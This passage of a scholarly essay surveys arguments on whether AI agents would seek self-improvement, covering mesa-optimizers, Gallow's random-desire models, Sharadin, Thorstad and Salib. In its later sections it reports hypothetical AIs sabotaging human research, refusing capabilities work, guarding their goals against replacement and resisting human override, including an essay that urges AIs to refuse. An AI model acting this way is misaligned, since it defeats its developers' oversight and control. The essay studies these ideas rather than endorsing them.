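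In their simple model, a system must handle N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Training can supply a total of P units of optimization. Producing a system that does x units of search for itself uses up f(x) of them, and training divides the rest among the N situations. The system's search isn't divided, because it can all go into whichever situation comes up. The total for each situation is therefore

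(P − f(x))/N + x

and the best x is the one where another unit of search would take N more units of training effort to produce. Suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best system does one unit of search and gets 50.5 units in total, barely more than the 50 it would get with no search. With ten situations, it does five units of search and gets 12.5 instead of 10. With twenty, all the training effort should go into search, which gives 10 instead of 5.

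Like the ten-task example, the model assumes that the general option doesn't require more resources as the number of tasks grows. This is its weakest assumption, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that f is not completely independent of the environment. Search is useful only if the system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good that would be, and more varied situations may require more of this knowledge. Many problems that are hard in general also become easy when one knows their special structure, so training may have to build much specialized knowledge into the searcher.

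A limit on model size is a separate reason to expect search. A list of every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, but a short program can solve any maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if training favours short programs strongly enough, it might produce a system that can solve all mazes after training on only one. This reason doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules already give perfect play.

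Limited memory favours search, but when running time is limited, it is better for training to do the work in advance and store the results as rules of thumb. Training may also never produce a system that searches, because it usually proceeds by small changes that each improve performance, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance.

In 2019 this argument was theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues expected to see mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. The argument still appears, for example in the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), and there is now some evidence for it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The network had no built-in planner, but it had learned to build paths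 forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and to abandon paths that ran into obstacles. When the researchers erased the long-term information in the 59 parts of the network that held these plans, its success rate dropped by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 parts lowered it by 10.5 percent. They concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

The evidence from chess is more mixed. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the engine Leela Chess Zero without its usual search program. They used the network's internal activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. They chose hard puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, and they do not claim that it looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of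 chess neural networks* (2025) extends the analysis to longer plans and alternative moves.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would evaluate each move. Without an explicit search program, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711. Training had given the network much of the benefit of search while letting it judge moves quickly. The network may also have learned some look-ahead of its own, so its strength is not strong evidence against Hubinger and colleagues.

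Each of the three networks plays only one game. They handle positions they have never seen, which is the kind of variety in the simple model, but the Sokoban planner can't play chess. So the evidence that training can produce search is much stronger than the evidence that it produces general capability by producing search. Developers can also avoid requiring generality by dividing the work among many specialized services, as Eric Drexler has proposed.

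### Choosing generality and being selected for it

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between the purpose someone optimized a system for and the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A designer shapes a bottle cap to keep water in, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. Similarly, an agent can have general capability because it chose to acquire it or because training selected for it.

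Suppose the repair program expects many kinds of fault and spends ten days learning general troubleshooting because it predicts that it will then complete more repairs. It has general capability as an instrumental goal. Now suppose that developers train a second program on a hundred kinds of fault and keep whatever changes to its weights raise its score. This process favours versatile programs, so the second program may become just as versatile without having versatility as a goal.

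On an ordinary day, nobody could tell the two programs apart. But if the firm announced that from now on only printers would break, the first would drop its general studies and read about printers, while the second would have no studies to drop. If both had a week free in the middle of a long contract, the first would probably study and the second might sit idle. Scores on a wide range of tasks can't show whether a system has capability as an instrumental goal, so one would have to look at how it behaves when the value of further capability changes.

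Much of what tailcalled describes is researchers selecting algorithms. They look for algorithms that do well on recurring problems, and they adopted networks suited to images because of how light interacts with the world. In that case the instrumental goal belongs to the researchers, who want a general system because it would be useful for many things. The system can be general without having that goal itself.

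The two routes can combine. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which gave plants fixed responses but humans brains that plan. Humans can then decide to go to school, which evolution never selected for directly. Similarly, training could produce a planner, which could then work out that more capability would serve its objective. This requires an objective that extends far enough into the future and some available actions that affect what the planner can do later. The Sokoban network plans, but it can only make moves around a board, and none of them would make it a better player.

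## The case that rationality alone predicts little

An agent might be able to improve itself, unlike the Sokoban network, and still have no reason to do so. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If she stopped to enhance her own cognition, you would wait longer for your milk. The example assumes that the enhancement would take more time than it saved on the errand. Similarly, Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail anyway.

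Some people suggested to Gallow that such pursuits would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for people. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. Bostrom can't easily make that assumption, because he also defends the orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. So Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia if we knew she was rational but knew nothing about what she wanted.

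### Desires drawn at random

In Gallow's model, a world is one way that everything might turn out. Each world has a utility, a number for how much Sia desires it, and she chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Gallow holds the decision fixed, including the available acts and their probable results, and draws the desires at random. Before the draw, he expects the same utility from every world, and he treats utilities above and below that average as equally likely. The utilities are also independent, so learning how much Sia likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes the others.

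An act passes Gallow's test for convergence if Sia's chance of choosing it from n acts is greater than 1/n. With ten acts, an 11 percent chance would be enough.

Gallow's Proposition 1 is that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires make the first more rational than the second, and infinitely many others make the second more rational. As Gallow says, this is no objection to instrumental convergence, which is a thesis about what agents are likely to do, since infinitely many desires could still be a tiny share of the total. His Proposition 3 is that if we draw Sia's desires at random, then for any two acts in any one-off decision, she is exactly as likely to prefer the first to the second as the reverse.

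However, a choice between three or more acts can be lopsided, and this produces the first of Gallow's three biases, toward acts that leave less to chance. He assumes here that the values of all worlds come from the same bell curve, and that no world can result from two different acts, because Sia may care which act she performs. (A Sia who loves calculating the digits of π might dislike taking a break, whatever the break achieved.) If an act leads to one world for certain, its expected utility is that world's value, which may be very high or very low. If an act could lead to any of a hundred worlds, the high and low values largely cancel out, and its expected utility will be close to the average. Acts with certain results are therefore more likely to rank first in expected utility, and also more likely to rank last.

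Suppose two acts each have a known result and a third could lead to any of a hundred equally likely worlds. Sia would choose the third about 25 percent of the time and each of the others about 37 percent. Gallow proves that in a decision with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, so the third act is already close to the minimum for three acts, which is 25 percent.

The second bias is toward keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two prizes, a and b. If she changes her desires now, her later self will choose a. If she keeps them, she will get whichever prize she now prefers. Even if she also cares about whether her desires change, she compares one random value, that of changing her desires and getting a, with the larger of two others, those of keeping her desires and getting a or b. When all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her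 desires two times out of three.

Sia is also biased toward acts that give her more choices later. In Gallow's example, each day brings a different prize, and she can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and she knows what they are, the first has a 10 percent chance of being her favourite, so she waits on the first day with a probability of 90 percent. The result here is the same whether Sia is "resolute", choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it, or "sophisticated", predicting what her later self will want and choosing her first move accordingly.

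This third bias seems the one that should favour self-improvement, but Gallow warns against equating more choices with survival or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. A resolute Sia is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because far more of her possible plans begin with playing.

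Gallow finds no bias toward cognitive enhancement. How much an act leaves to chance has no simple connection with whether it makes Sia smarter. He thinks enhancement, if anything, leaves more to chance, because she won't know what kinds of choices she will make afterwards. Even a real bias might not make an act likely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. Gallow calls the thesis of instrumental convergence "mostly false", though with some grains of truth.

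### Adding an act that makes later acts better

Jeremy Gillen objected on the discussion forum LessWrong that none of these models contain actions like those on Bostrom's list. Gallow replied, in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, that he had set out to prove things about every decision, not about a particular one.

Gillen then argued that Proposition 3 addresses the wrong question. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan, but the best plan of all might still almost always begin with improving technology. Similarly, a given city dweller is no more likely to win a lottery than a given villager with the same number of tickets, but the winner will probably live in the city because more people live there.

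Gillen wanted to know how likely Sia is to choose a particular *first* action. Gallow addresses this in his treatment of sequential decisions, since the prize game is about whether she waits on the first day. But in that game the only advantage of waiting is that more choices follow, and no action makes Sia better at anything.

Whether an agent's desires would favour such an action depends on what those desires are about. Suppose a program can work or study on its first day, and has five actions to choose from on its second. If it worked, those actions lead to only two different outcomes, but if it studied, they lead to those two and three more. A program that cares only about the outcome never does worse by studying, and if we draw its desires at random, it does better three times in five. But if it cares about the whole history, and we draw a value for each history independently, the history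 it most prefers is equally likely to begin with work or study, because five histories begin with each.

Gillen's argument therefore works for agents that care about results and don't much mind how they get them. Gallow has a good reason to allow for other agents, but his independence assumption goes much further. Under that assumption, we could know that Sia loves a history with 60 repairs and still have no evidence about how she would feel about a nearly identical history with 61. Few goals that anyone has described are like this. Still, in the LessWrong exchange Gallow asked his critics which probability distribution he should have used instead, which is a fair question for anyone who makes claims about "most" goals.

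Even with independent desires, a model much like Gallow's can produce a bias toward learning. Suppose a program will press one of two unlabelled buttons, one of which gives prize a and the other prize b. It can study first to learn which button gives which prize. As in Gallow's model of desire preservation, there are four worlds, since the program either studies or doesn't and gets either a or b. If it studies, it gets the prize it prefers. If it doesn't, it has an even chance of each prize, so its expected utility is the average of the values of those two worlds. If the values of all four worlds are drawn independently from the same bell curve, studying has the higher expected utility about 70 percent of the time.

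In this example the program can't predict which button it will press after studying, but it can predict which prize it will get. Learning can therefore leave less to chance, contrary to Gallow's suggestion about enhancement. The example concerns missing information, but a bounded agent could also gain from better reasoning, for instance if it had the labels but couldn't yet read them. Gallow's model doesn't cover that kind of gain, because Sia is ideally rational from the start.

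The bias disappears if studying takes long enough. If prize b is gone by the time the program finishes studying, then studying guarantees it prize a, while pressing a button immediately gives it an even chance of either prize. By Proposition 3, random desires are then equally likely to favour studying or pressing immediately. So the example supports the value claim, but it supports the pursuit claim only where learning takes little away from the agent's other options.

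### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin examines the idea of promoting a goal instead of counting desires. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Opening an umbrella promotes staying dry in the rain, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Bostrom's argument needs the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have.

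If promoting a goal means making success more probable, one has to say more probable than what. Sharadin goes through three baselines that philosophers have proposed, and finds a counterexample to each:

- Doing nothing. Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton only by leaving the hiring committee alone. Doing nothing then promotes Artie's goal, but it can't make success more probable than doing nothing does.
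- Not doing the action in question. Artie can be sure of the job by writing to either the department chair or the dean, and would write to the dean if not to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees the job, but it doesn't make success any more probable than it would otherwise have been.
- The probability just beforehand. Artie now wants tenure and will probably publish regularly, so the chance of success is already about 91 percent. Publishing only now and then would give a 75 percent chance, so it would count as working against tenure, although never publishing would give only 0.1 percent.

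Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only compared with some other action. Publishing occasionally, for example, promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

Bostrom's claim then also needs a contrast, and Sharadin thinks no single contrast makes it both true and alarming. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. They are more likely to choose between extreme and moderate resources, and for many goals that choice makes no difference. You can buy a stick of gum just as surely with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin compares the argument with a warning that Brett, almost whatever he wants, would do better to eat people than to eat poison. This is true of most people, and it would be worrying only if Brett were likely to have no other options.

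Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating more and more digits of π, for which extra resources always seem useful. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Even for those that are, having resources is different from trying to get them. Trying to get an extreme amount is harder than trying to get a moderate amount, and it may fail in worse ways.

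On the other main account of promotion, the fit-based account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the goal describes, whether or not it makes success more likely. If Sia wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, each grain she counts brings the world closer to that goal. But if you want to buy a stick of gum, having a million and one dollars instead of a million brings the world no closer to one in which you've bought it. Sharadin concludes that on this account extreme resources promote only goals that involve extreme resources.

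That reasoning seems to rule out preparation, which an account of instrumental reasons has to allow for. If the repair program spends a day reading old fault reports, every broken machine is still broken that evening, so studying wouldn't promote repairs. Sharadin mentions that defenders of the fit-based account usually combine it with a probabilistic one for this sort of reason, which brings back the problem of contrasts.

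The contrastive account is more useful here because, on that account, a claim about self-improvement such as "studying promotes the repair program's goal" is incomplete until it names an alternative to studying. If the alternative is sitting idle, studying promotes the goal on either contract, but if the alternative is starting work, it does so only on the hundred-day contract and not on the forty-day one. The relevant alternatives are those the agent actually has, and sitting idle is seldom the best of them for a busy agent.

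### How far an agent would go

Thorstad grants that people pursue some of the things on Bostrom's list, but argues that they do so within limits. He hopes to receive a salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone tries to take over the world. The claim that many agents would pursue power is therefore much weaker than what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Arguments that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power depend on the stronger claim.

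A common argument is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, meaning those with goals people would not want them to have, and that such agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad objects that an agent could be misaligned because it cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument works only if the agents are nearly indifferent to disempowering humanity, or want something else enough to outweigh their concern about doing so.

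Researchers have seen training produce the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad doubts that such failures will become catastrophic as systems learn from broader data, because language models understand human instructions and morality much better than these simple agents did. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act during a long task, and a system can understand a moral rule without giving it much weight.

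This objection does not count against the narrower claim about self-improvement, which does not require pursuit to a catastrophic degree. A repair program that spends ten days studying old fault reports pursues self-improvement about as moderately as Thorstad pursues money. But the distinction between moderate and catastrophic pursuit limits what one can infer from that behaviour. The program may study until further study stops being worthwhile and never try to take over the firm's other servers. To predict that it would try, one needs to know what else it values and what its other options are.

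Thorstad concludes from Gallow's results that strong predictions about agents require substantive assumptions about their nature and motives, a general lesson he calls "nothing from nothing". He makes the same objection to theorems meant to show that most goals favour seeking power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis and describes Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments as primarily negative. Gallow and Thorstad find too little support for convergence on power, which leaves room for a better argument.

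The argument about bounded learning agents does make substantive assumptions. It covers only agents whose later performance matters to them and who don't know which tasks are coming, which excludes the milk errand and the stick of gum. It also doesn't have to rely on sampling goals at random. *The Veto Variable* (2026), for example, argues that the possibility of human override disadvantages an agent whatever its goals. It accepts that Gallow found only biases, but derives its claim from premises about agents that persist over time, without assuming any distribution over goals.

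An argument for self-improvement could likewise start from an agent's circumstances. It would still have to rule out agents that dislike changing or would rather be working, and Gallow is right that intelligence alone doesn't rule them out. It would also have to deal with the billionaire example. Even an agent that cares about the distant future, faces unpredictable tasks and is sure to do better with more capability may have a better option than acquiring it.

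## The case that an agent would decline to improve itself

The standard list of convergent goals includes both self-improvement and goal preservation, and the two can conflict. An agent that keeps its present goals will keep working toward them, so it has a reason to avoid anything that might change them, including rewriting itself. Omohundro saw this as a reason for an agent to modify itself carefully, but Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to.

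### An AI in its maker's position

Salib starts from the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the claim that it is hard to give a highly capable system the goals its maker intends. People usually combine these premises to argue that advanced AI threatens humanity, but none of them requires the maker to be human. An AI that builds a more capable AI may therefore create a competitor that takes its resources or destroys it. This matters to the first AI even if it doesn't care about surviving, because its goal may then not be achieved.

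In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts taking apart the hardware the first AI runs on. The first AI tries to disable it, but the stronger AI has learned to protect itself and destroys the first.

A successor with the same goal as the first AI may still be its rival. Suppose the first AI copies its objective function, the formula that scored it in training, into the successor. If the formula gives each system credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal. They would have no reason to compete if both got credit for every paper clip in the world, but Salib expects such formulas to be unusual, because a system learns very little from rewards that arrive whatever it does.

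The first AI could instead connect both systems to a single objective function, so that they always receive the same score. Salib thinks this fails too, because a trained system may not want what its objective function measures. An AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal. A successor trained on the same rewards might discover that casting clips is more efficient, and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would see it as a failure because it wasted metal on casting.

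The original AI can't easily copy its real goal either. Its objective function is readable code, but its learned goal is spread across billions of parameters that neither people nor the AI can interpret. Salib concludes that AIs would find alignment roughly as hard as people do.

Salib gives several reasons to expect learned goals to differ from the training objective. Many goals earn the same rewards during training, and concrete goals are easier to plan around. People plan their mornings around food, for example, rather than around how many descendants they will have. These reasons are strongest for a system trained from scratch. A successor made by training the original a little further starts with the original's goals, and Salib gives less reason to think it would lose them.

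### Editing oneself or building a successor

Salib thinks the argument applies equally whether an agent edits itself or builds a possible rival, though editing itself might seem safer. Either way, the agent has to ask whether the resulting system will pursue the goals the agent has now. If that system will want to cast paper clips, an agent that bends metal has the same reason not to become it as not to build it. The argument is about preserving goals, so it doesn't matter whether the edited system would count as the same agent.

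A backup helps an agent preserve its goals only if something with those goals controls the backup. If an agent edits itself and its goals change, the new version has its own goals to preserve, so it has a reason not to restore the old one. An agent that instead edits a copy of itself in a closed environment stays in control, provided it can contain the copy and tell what the copy wants.

The economist Gans made a similar argument earlier, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He modelled a paperclip-making AI that might prevent the development of systems for gaining power. Such systems would pose the same control problem for the AI as the AI poses for people, and could deprive it of resources for making paperclips. Salib points out that the model depends on two debatable assumptions: that the AI can improve itself only by creating narrower systems that specialize in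 accumulating power, and that it cannot solve the alignment problem. In his VoxEU column *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans warns that the optimistic conclusion may fail if AIs can improve without rewriting themselves, or can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. Salib's argument doesn't need the first assumption, but it is open to versions of both objections in Gans's column.

### Seeing the danger in time

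Salib identifies three abilities that determine whether an agent declines to improve itself: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. Caution matters only while the agent has the first two abilities but not the third. An agent that doesn't see the risk will go ahead, and one that can align its successor has little to fear.

Of the three abilities, Salib thinks recognizing the risk will probably come first, then self-improvement, then alignment. To recognize the risk, an agent has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Salib argues that to improve itself deliberately, it needs both that understanding and advanced knowledge of machine learning. Alignment should come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build a capable and aligned one, so an agent looking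 for a way to build an aligned system would probably find many ways to build capable but unaligned ones along the way.

Salib also cites people and the models available in May 2024 as evidence. Most people can understand the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could explain the risk argument, including the version about AIs building AIs, but did not yet seem very good at machine learning research.

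The claim that self-improvement requires awareness of the risk is the weakest part of this ranking. A repair program could automatically test small changes to its own settings and keep those that fixed more faults, without representing itself as having goals. Salib excludes systems that people use to improve AI if those systems have no model of their own goals, because the classic argument is about rational agents. This is a fair answer to the classic argument, but it does not cover a good deal of possible AI improvement. An agent may also understand a danger and give it little weight, as it may with a moral rule.

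Salib predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human capability, at least if AIs have any influence over it. AIs that learned to improve themselves before recognizing the risk of doing so would start, then stop once they recognized it. Developers have largely decided whether to build stronger systems, so continued progress is weak evidence against this prediction.

### Improvements that leave goals alone

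An agent that moves to a faster processor can keep running the same program. Salib accepts that better hardware is a "relatively limited and low-risk" form of self-improvement, but adds that the agent might have to take many steps in the physical world, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, and that people could notice and stop it. Salib also says that a very large increase in speed might create new priorities. A simulated human brain running at enormous speed would face different opportunities and would find it hard to deal with a world that was slow by comparison.

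Neither qualification gives the repair program much reason not to rent a second server. It doesn't need a factory to do so, and the increase in speed is modest. Even a large increase might change what the program does to achieve its final goal without changing the goal itself.

Making copies is harder to assess. A copy starts with the same goals, but if the original's goal is to maximize the metal that *it* bends, the copy's goal is to maximize the metal that the copy bends, so they compete. Salib thinks such self-referential goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. But a system rewarded for its own repairs could still learn the goal of keeping the machines working, whoever repairs them, and a copy would then help it. Salib also warns that large groups of agents, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that don't match their members'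 goals. An agent could reduce both risks by giving each copy a short task and deleting the copy afterwards.

Whether ordinary learning puts an agent's goals at risk depends on how the agent learns. The repair program can read old fault reports and keep notes in a file without changing its weights, but if it retrains itself on the reports, its weights change and its goals might change too. The argument against self-improvement is strongest for retraining, changing the core of the agent's design and building powerful independent successors. It is much weaker for taking notes, using better tools, renting more computing power or building a narrow helper.

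A bounded agent that only wants to do its job better could still use the safe methods of self-improvement, even if they produce only small gains and fears about runaway AI concern the riskier methods. Small improvements might also help it understand itself well enough to make larger changes safely.

### Who would go first

The argument may apply to some agents more than others. An agent that wants only paper clips can state its goal in one line, so it might pass that goal on more easily than an agent with something like human values could. The least humane agents would then have the least reason to decline to improve themselves. But a goal that is simple to state can still be hard to find in a network's weights, and Salib's metal-bending AI can't locate its own simple goal. A simple goal helps mainly when it is written explicitly in the agent's program, which Omohundro expected self-improving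 systems to arrange.

Other agents may not care whether their later versions share their goals. A program that cares only about today's repairs loses nothing if tomorrow's version has different goals, so it lacks that reason for caution. But it also gains nothing from being more capable tomorrow, so it has little reason to improve itself. It would still do so if the benefit came the same day, or if someone told it to.

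An argument that most agents would decline to improve themselves doesn't show that all of them would, and even a few that do improve may outcompete the others. Suppose twenty agents can improve themselves, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of declining. The chance that all twenty decline is only about 12 percent.

Salib answers that AIs might coordinate better than people. They could show one another their code, or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. There might also be very few of them at first. Salib suggests that the situation may be a "stag hunt", in which each agent would rather hold back as long as the others do. A stag hunt is easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by going ahead whatever the others do. A small group of AIs might even sabotage human research to stop people from building stronger systems.

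The online essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* addresses a related argument to AI systems themselves. It argues that the models companies use for AI research would be creating their own replacements, and that a company may discard each model as soon as it has a better one. One commenter replied that an AI might think a rival company's AI would "forge ahead anyway", much as people do. Another answered that people race partly because they are unsure how real the danger is, and that more capable AIs would be less unsure. That would help only with races caused by uncertainty, because two AIs that agreed about the danger might still race if neither could check that the other had stopped.

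Refusing to improve also doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps its goals. The essay acknowledges that a company can punish refusals or try again until a system complies. An agent that expects its developers to replace it anyway may prefer to help build a successor that shares some of its goals. Wanting to preserve its goals then gives it a reason to take part in improvement.

People playing AIs in tabletop exercises have reached Salib's conclusion. A commenter on the essay described a game in which several misaligned AIs refused to start rapid self-improvement because they didn't think they could control the resulting superintelligences. In another game, an American AI stopped contributing to capabilities research until its developer gave control to people it trusted, but it was willing to sabotage Chinese progress. The games show that people find this reasoning natural when they play an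 AI, but are not evidence of what a trained system would do.

### Aligning a successor to oneself

The short post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* reaches much the same conclusion as Salib and makes an exception for an agent that is unaligned with people but can solve alignment for itself. Such an agent could endanger people yet have no reason to fear its successor.

An AI may have advantages over people in solving that problem. One reply in the discussion *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("FOOM" is slang for very rapid self-improvement) argues that a slightly superhuman AI could model itself, inspect its own workings and experiment on copies much better than people can. The AI also needs only a better system that resembles itself, while people are trying to give human values to a very different kind of system. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to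 work on capabilities research* adds that the AI may have access to the process that created it, which has already produced one system with its goals and so might produce others with similar goals.

Salib answers that an AI with access to its own weights still has to understand them. Instead of reading its goals from the weights, it could compare its behavior with that of an altered copy, but such tests can miss differences in goals. In the experiment with keys and chests, the wrong goal didn't show when chests outnumbered keys, only when there were twice as many keys as chests. An agent testing its successor would have to think of the situations in which their goals might lead them to act differently, including some that only the more capable successor could bring about.

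Testing also takes time, which gives an agent a reason not to improve itself too quickly. If each round of improvement had an independent 5 percent chance of changing the agent's goals, they would stay the same through ten rounds only about 60 percent of the time. But the commenter who thinks AIs could improve themselves safely expects that an AI with an early lead of a few months could improve carefully and still stay ahead of less careful rivals.

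Another commenter suggested that if alignment is only just beyond human ability, a slightly smarter machine might solve it. The reply was that a machine that worked on alignment instead of its assigned capabilities research would already have accepted the argument against improving itself. Both points fit Salib's view, which predicts that an agent will delay improving itself until it can align its successor. If solving alignment took an AI a week, the argument would make little difference to how capable it eventually became.

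An agent also doesn't need to be certain that its goals will survive before it chooses to improve itself. One reply in the discussion of FOOM is that an agent may do better to build a more powerful successor that shares only some of its important goals than to risk never improving. An agent that maximizes expected utility would accept some chance of losing its goals if the gain were large enough, so even if self-improvement is risky, the agent might not decline it.

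## When improvement is worth its cost

An agent that will accept some risk to its goals for a large enough gain has to estimate both the gain and what it must give up to get it. In the simplest case, it gives up nothing.

### Free information

Suppose an agent must choose between two boxes. Box B holds a reward of 6. Box A holds 10 or 0 with equal chance, which averages 5, so the agent should take B. If it could look inside A first, it would take A when A held 10 and B otherwise, for an average of 8. Looking therefore adds 2 to the 6 it would get from B. The agent should look if the penalty for looking is 1, but not if it is 3.

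Good, who had earlier written about ultraintelligent machines, proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Write P(e) for the probability of learning e, and U(Aⱼ | e) for the expected utility of act Aⱼ once the agent has learned it. Then

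maxⱼ Σₑ P(e) U(Aⱼ | e) ≤ Σₑ P(e) maxⱼ U(Aⱼ | e)

The left side is the agent's expected payoff if it picks a single act before it learns anything. The right side is its expected payoff if it picks the best act for each thing it might learn. It could still pick the same act every time, so the right side can't be smaller. For example, a test of box A that is right 80 percent of the time raises the expected payoff from 6 to 7. A test that is right 60 percent of the time doesn't raise it, because even after a favourable result A is worth only 6, which the agent can expect without the test.

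Philosophers disagree about how far the theorem extends. The proof assumes that looking doesn't change what the agent can get. If the owner of box B saw the agent looking and cut B's payoff to 1, looking would give only 5.5 on average. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that looking before you act can be a mistake even when looking is free. They think you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and look only when looking lets you do that. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least on the plausible theories of how such agents should decide.

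None of these exceptions gives the repair program much reason to avoid old fault reports. A better reason is that reading them takes time.

### Thinking takes resources too

The decision theorist Leonard Savage noticed in 1967 that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The theory models agents as already knowing everything that follows from what they know, so thinking has no value for them.

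*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) deals with this by treating the result of a calculation the agent hasn't done as one more uncertain fact. In one of its examples, an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. If the agent thinks the two are equally likely, it expects $100 if it chooses now and $150 if it does the calculation first, so the calculation is worth up to $50. An agent with pencil and paper should probably take the $100, but one with a laptop should calculate, since a laptop can test a number of that size in well under a second.

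Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this kind of comparison into a general rule. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the number of computations an optimal agent expects to do is at most the value of perfect information divided by the reduction in payoff from each computation. Perfect information about box A is worth 2, so if each computation lowers the payoff by 0.1, the agent should expect to do no more than 20. Occasionally it may do far more, because the evidence can keep returning to an even balance.

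An agent that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early. Suppose the agent can run several independent tests of box A, each right 60 percent of the time. One test is worth nothing, as before. But two favourable results would raise the value of A to about 6.9, and the chance of this makes a pair of tests worth 0.24. If each test lowers the payoff by 0.05, the agent should run both, but an agent that judged each test separately would never run the first. Self-improvement can work the same way. Learning to program might not help the repair program fix any faults until it also learns which of its checks it could automate.

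The value of finding something out also depends on the agent's other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one action is equally likely to yield 1.5 or −1.5, and another is equally likely to yield 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out what either action yields reduces the agent's total reward by 0.2. If the agent's only other option yields 0, it should investigate the first action. If that option yields 1, it should start with the second.

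Deciding how long to think also takes thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The saver can pick an amount, or first pick a method for working out the amount, or first think about how to pick a method, and so on without end. Lipman proved that if a modeller keeps adding options like these, possibly through an infinite sequence, the process eventually reaches a complete set of the agent's options as the agent perceives them. The agent then takes whichever option looks best, without having to go through the sequence.

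Thorstad doubts that models like this describe the problems that bounded agents face, because each further level takes much more effort and soon adds little benefit. In practice, a bounded agent will often use a quick rule of thumb and accept some mistakes. Checking the rule too rarely leads to some bad decisions, but checking it all the time wastes effort. Similarly, an agent that never missed a worthwhile improvement would have to investigate nearly every improvement it could think of.

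This matters for the pursuit claim because an agent has to act on the return it expects. In Lipman's view, agents choose what they perceive to be best, and their perceptions may be badly wrong. An agent that underestimates the benefits of study could rationally choose never to study, and would then never discover its mistake.

### Unpaid time now and higher reward later

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward in each of T periods. It can instead spend the first k periods improving itself, during which it earns nothing, and then earn 1 + g in each period that remains. Improving itself is worthwhile if

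(T − k)(1 + g) > T

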